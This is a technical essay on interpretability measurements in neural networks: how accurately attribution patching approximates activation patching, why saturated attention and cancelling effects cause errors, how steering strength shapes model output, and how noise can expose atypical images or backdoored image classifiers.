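Activation patching replaces a model's activation on one prompt with its value on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that the method is also called causal tracing and interchange intervention. A standard example is the indirect object identification task. GPT-2 Small continues the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the model answers "John" instead. The experimenter runs this second prompt, replaces one activation with its value from the first, and measures how far the difference between the two names' logits moves back toward its value on the first prompt.

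Write a for the current activation, δ for the change that turns it into the replacement, and M for the metric. The true effect of the patch is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

and the first-order estimate, known as attribution patching, is

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

The idea comes from Nanda's 2023 write-up *Attribution Patching*. One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives δ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient, so three passes cover the whole network. Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each replacement. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes. Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster in this case.

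In GPT-2 Small, Nanda found that the estimates were good for attention heads and most layer outputs, but bad for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. The linear range of normalisation helps to explain this. A single head usually contributes little to the stream, so swapping its output moves the stream by a small fraction of its length. Swapping the whole stream can move it by more than its own length, and normalisation already deviates from linearity by 10% when the stream moves by a fifth of its length. The first MLP in this model acts partly as an extension of the token embedding, and there is little reason to expect a network to respond smoothly between the embeddings of two different words.

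Later in 2023, Syed, Rager and Conmy applied the estimate to the connections between components and reported that it found circuits better than an automated search by activation patching. In *AtP* (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They used it as a filter, ranking components by their estimates and patching them from the top down. Overestimating a component's effect then adds only one extra pass, but a component with a large effect and a tiny estimate may never be checked. The filter found the most important components with less compute than patching random subsets or blocks, and it worked only somewhat less well when the two prompts were unrelated texts.

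### How large the errors are

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It covers fourteen combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For each combination, Zhang and Wang averaged the absolute errors of the estimates for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. They also tested three refinements. The first adds the second-order term ½δᵀHδ, the second applies this correction five times on the way from a to a + δ, and the third is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at ten points along the same path.

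| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order term | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, later year | 7.4% | 0.6% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too costly |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
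| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

(In the "later year" task, the model completes a range of years with a year after the first.)

In the second and third rows, the error falls from just under 20% to 3% or 4%, so most of the error came from curvature between the two activations. The errors on the factual tasks are harder to explain. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the average gradient along the whole path, multiplied by δ, equals the true effect. The last two columns approximate this average in different ways and agree to within half a percentage point, which suggests that both have converged. They should then match the measured effect, but they are off by 41% and 64%. Perhaps the measured intervention differs in some detail from the one the gradients describe. Until someone finds the reason, these rows are weak evidence that factual recall is especially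 nonlinear.

The metric itself can also add curvature. Zhang and Wang use the log-probability of the correct token. If a token has a probability of 0.5 and its logit rises by 3, the gradient predicts a gain of 1.5 in log-probability, but the actual gain is 0.64, even if the logit responds in exact proportion to the intervention. An online version of *How to use and interpret activation patching* reports that most patching effects are linear and additive in logits, and that probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold. Repeating the comparison with logit differences would show how much of the error comes from the network rather than the metric.

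First-order estimates can rank heads usefully even when they get the sizes of the effects badly wrong. Kendall's rank correlation between estimated and true effects ranged from 0.35 on Pythia-410M to 0.72 on Gemma-2-2B's factual task. If there are no ties, the estimates put between 68% and 86% of pairs of heads in the right order. In GPT-2, they recovered 19 of the 20 heads with the largest effects on indirect object identification. But they can still badly misrank a single head. One that detects repeated names ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by its estimate, which was 4.4 times too small.

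The errors are systematic. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in a small GPT-2 example. The errors on one prompt mostly shared a sign, and each component's error tended to recur on other prompts of the same task, so averaging over more prompts doesn't remove them. In two Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, measuring effects exactly on a few prompts and correcting the estimates for the rest reduced the error of average effects on factual recall by 75% to 79%.

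These estimates may not carry over to a new kind of model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching's estimates with the true effects of patching in π0.5, a model that controls robots, and found a correlation of only 0.089. Of all the types of instruction change, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect for changes to directions, but their true effect was negative.

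### A head that has made up its mind

Kramár and colleagues traced many of the missed components to saturated attention. Suppose a head gives one position a weight of 0.99 and another the remaining 0.01. The first position's score is higher by ln 99, or about 4.6. A patch that removes this difference makes both weights 0.5, so the first weight falls by 0.49. The softmax derivative p(1 − p) is 0.0099, so the first-order estimate is a fall of 0.0099 × 4.6, or about 0.05.

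| Estimate of the change in weight | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the start | −0.05 |
| Gradient and second-order term at the start | −0.15 |
| Gradient halfway along the path | −0.38 |
| Average of ten gradients along the path | −0.49 |
| True change | −0.49 |

The second-order term helps little because the slope and curvature are both close to zero at the starting point. The gradient overestimates the change when the patch instead starts from equal weights and restores the lead. The slope there is 0.25, so the predicted rise is 1.15, but the weight can rise by at most 0.5. Attribution patching therefore underestimates or overestimates the same difference depending on the direction of the patch.

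*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives a general rule that a small attention weight α becomes large only after its score has changed by about log(1/α), which is 4.6 for α = 0.01. It also suggests that the problem depends on what the experimenter replaces. Swapping a whole internal state while holding the attention weights fixed preserved 90% of the effect, so most of that effect did not depend on changes in attention. Queries and keys, by contrast, can act only through the attention weights, and they made up many of the components that Kramár and colleagues' estimates missed.

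The fix recomputes the attention softmax with the patched query or key, which gives the exact change in the attention weights, and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less computation than two forward passes.

A head can also look unimportant because two positions carry the same information. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give the example of a head with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on positions with values 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 1. Removing either of the first two positions moves all the weight to the other one, and the output is still 1. Removing both reduces it to 0. The gradient with respect to score j is

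pⱼ Σ pₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where pₖ is the weight on position k and gₖ is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The first two positions have the same g, so their term vanishes, and the third has no weight. Here the derivative agrees with single replacements, and both miss the effect of losing the two positions together. A perfect estimate of activation patching would therefore still not be a perfect measure of importance.

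### Effects that cancel and components that step in

A component can affect the output directly and through later layers. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating either one can make the component look unimportant. Suppose the direct effect is +2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.8, so the total is 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −1.98, the estimated total is 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

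Kramár and colleagues address this cancellation by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When the blocked layer is the one that carries the indirect effect, the direct effect is no longer cancelled. In the example, if the model has 36 layers and one of them carries the whole indirect effect, the estimate rises from 0.02 to about 0.08. That may be enough to select the component for exact testing, but it doesn't give the right size. The method needs one backward pass per layer, and it helps less when the experimenter averages over many prompts, because the cancellation usually differs between prompts.

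Later components may also compensate for one that the experimenter has removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when an attention layer was removed, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so would encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation for individual attention heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. For many heads in the later layers, other components made up for part of the effect of removing the head, but rarely all of it.

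Normalisation causes some of this repair. Edin and colleagues explain that removing a component usually shortens the residual stream, and the next normalisation step enlarges everything that remains. This part of the repair begins with the smallest perturbation, so an ordinary gradient includes it. A backup head may behave differently. Nanda describes heads in GPT-2 Small whose reactions are strong at intermediate points but cancel over the full replacement. The gradient then assigns a large effect to a head that the model can replace without loss. This is wrong as an estimate of activation patching, but it can still indicate that the head normally does something.

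### What the repairs cost

| Repair | Extra computation | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the softmax | Under two forward passes for all queries and keys | Saturation in the patched head |
| Block one layer's gradient at a time | One backward pass per layer | Cancelling effects |
| Add the second-order term | One backward pass per component | Moderate curvature in later layers |
| Integrated gradients, ten points | Ten backward passes per component, in place of one | Strong but smooth curvature |

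Recomputing the softmax corrects only the first nonlinear step after the patch. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of an MLP unit's activation function with the curvature of the whole path from the unit to the output. The path's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with only the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%.

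The second-order term is practical to compute for models with 8 billion parameters or more, where it took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task. Integrated gradients for each head would have taken about 25 GPU-days. But a single second-order step can overshoot. On Pythia-410M in the first table, it doubled the error because the patch was too large for a two-term Taylor series.

The same term also shows which estimates need correcting. Zhang and Wang divide the size of ½δᵀHδ by the size of the first-order estimate. This ratio is the relative error from curvature for the full-size patch, so it measures how far the patch lies outside the linear range. If the ratio is 1, an experimenter would have to shrink the patch to about a tenth of its size to bring the error down to 10%. On GPT-2, correcting only the components with a ratio above 0.1 achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting every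 component, with 28% of the computation.

One form of integrated gradients saves compute by moving the embeddings of the whole prompt from one text to the other and averaging the gradients for all connections at once. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes it as a remedy for points where the metric is locally flat. But everything in the network changes along this path, so the result may differ from the effect of replacing one component alone.

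Edin and colleagues change the backward pass. They soften the softmax so that redundant positions no longer cancel, treat the divisor in normalisation as a constant, and halve gradients where two factors depend on the same input. To illustrate the halving, they multiply 4X by 5X at X = 3. Reducing X to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient predicts a drop of 360. Half the gradient gives exactly the right drop, but it would be wrong for a small change. If X falls only to 2.7, the product falls by 34.2, while the gradient predicts 36 and half the gradient predicts 18.

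This method achieved the best results on a benchmark for finding circuits, but Zhang and Wang found it less accurate than plain attribution patching for individual heads in 12 of 13 tests. The two results are compatible because Edin and colleagues estimate the effect of removing several components together, while Zhang and Wang measure the effect of replacing one.

### Behaviour against steering strength

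The same question applies to steering, which adds a vector v times a strength α to the residual stream. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) expresses the strength as a fraction of the activation's length and varies it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The smallest nonzero strength, 0.1, is therefore already at the edge of the range in which Luick found a proportional response.

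Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, measured the effect of steering across a range of strengths in eleven language models, using twelve concepts, including joy, mathematics and programming. At each strength, they generated 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts, and another model judged whether the concept was present. As strength increased, the share of texts with the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, changing little at first, then rising steeply, then levelling off.

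An S-shape does not require any threshold inside the network. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also analyse a simplified model in which every logit changes in exact proportion to α. If M is the rate at which a token's logit rises, its probability p changes at the rate

dp/dα = p(M − M̄)

where M̄ is the average rate over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A rare token starts slowly because p is small. As steering favours tokens with high rates, M̄ rises, and once it exceeds a token's own M, the token's probability falls again. Take three tokens with logits 0, α − 2 and 2α − 6. The second token's probability is 12% at α = 0, 58% at α = 3 and 12% again at α = 6. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found this rise and fall for most of the relevant tokens in real models too.

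Counting the sampled texts that contain a word hides the start of the curve even more. A word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand becomes a hundred times more likely, but it will probably not appear in a few hundred samples. A flat start is therefore weak evidence of suppression, as it is with KL curves.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the damage from steering by the average prediction loss on a million tokens of web text. The loss rose roughly in proportion to the square of the steering strength α when α was near zero, and levelled off when α was large. The change in a token's probability is proportional to α when α is small, so halving a small α halves the intended effect but removes about three quarters of the damage. At large strengths, the steering vector v dominates the residual stream, normalisation removes its length, and the output no longer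 depends on the prompt. At α = 200, steering towards joy made words such as "happiness" and "laughter" the most likely next tokens, and steering towards mathematics favoured "algebra" and "geometric".

A network's activations can keep shifting steadily with steering strength after the quality of its text has begun to decline. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured both in Qwen3.6-27B. When the same steering was applied at every token, increasing its strength moved activations at layer 32 steadily further, but the prediction loss also rose and a judge rated the text as less coherent. A steady internal response is therefore a poor indicator of how strong the steering can be before the text becomes unusable.

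The location of the intervention also matters. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) multiplied attention keys by a factor and found that the effect saturated almost immediately as the factor increased. This would be expected if the scaled scores quickly pushed the softmax to its limit. Increasing the number of steered layers instead made the effect rise smoothly.

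No single steering strength works in every case. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes large differences between behaviours and cites concepts for which steering has the opposite of the intended effect. When steering English text towards Chinese, Finlayson and colleagues found that the best strength also varied between activations. A derivative can provide the initial direction for each prompt, but finding the maximum useful strength requires trying several.

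### Small noise and large noise

Large perturbations can also be informative, regardless of how well a linear estimate predicts their effects. Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, add random noise with standard deviation σ after every activation function of an image classifier, without changing the image or the weights. They repeat this many times and record the predicted classes. These predictions depend on the image when the noise is small, but almost entirely on the network when it is large.

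In a ReLU network, positive homogeneity makes it possible to write an activation in a late layer as

σv + r

where v depends on the noise and the weights but not on the image, and r has a limit on its size that doesn't depend on σ. As σ grows, σv overwhelms r, and all images produce the same distribution of predicted classes. Steering with a very large α loses the prompt in a similar way, although there normalisation is responsible.

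Ren and colleagues define the escape noise of an image as the lowest noise level σ at which its original class wins in at most half the runs. In a ResNet-18, a typical photograph of a horse kept its class at σ = 0.2, while the predictions for an unusual one soon changed to "bird" or "airplane" as the noise increased. Images with low escape noise tended to be those that other methods identify as atypical or memorised. Measuring escape noise requires only one trained network, while those methods require training many.

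Escape noise depends on the winning class's lead as well as on the gain, so it isn't a derivative, even though it belongs to the small-noise regime. In a linear network with two classes and symmetric noise, the original class would win more than half the runs at every σ, so the escape noise would be infinite. A finite value requires more than two classes or a nonlinear response.

Comparisons between networks need more care because their activations can differ in scale. Ren and colleagues found that escape noise fell as they trained networks on a larger share of random labels. But rescaling the weights around a ReLU layer can double its activations without changing the network's output, and noise with the same σ is then half as large relative to them. Stating σ as a fraction of each layer's typical activation would correct for this difference in scale.

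Ren and colleagues used large noise to look for backdoors, which attackers create by training a network to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern. Clean networks spread their predictions over many classes, while networks with backdoors predicted the attacker's class in most runs. The result held for five kinds of attack but was weaker in vision transformers. A derivative at an ordinary image would not reveal this bias directly, because the bias appears only once the noise overwhelms the image.

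### Which conclusions need a finite intervention

The gradient is the right measurement for questions about the derivative itself, such as which small change to an activation raises a given logit fastest. The measured effect of a finite intervention would only add curvature. Gradients are also reasonable for choosing which components to examine first, provided each replacement is small compared with the residual stream and missing a few components is acceptable.

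To test whether a component is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, an experimenter has to actually replace it, because the claim is about the effect of the full change. If several components can perform the same function, the experimenter has to replace them together. Finding the useful range of a steering vector or the position of a plateau boundary requires measurements at several perturbation sizes, because the slope at the starting point doesn't show either one.

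The hardest claim to support with gradients alone is that a component has no effect, because a saturated head and an irrelevant one can both have a gradient near zero. After testing the components with the highest estimates, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining ones and compare the results with and without each component. If the effects roughly add, this gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect the estimates missed, without the need to patch every component separately.
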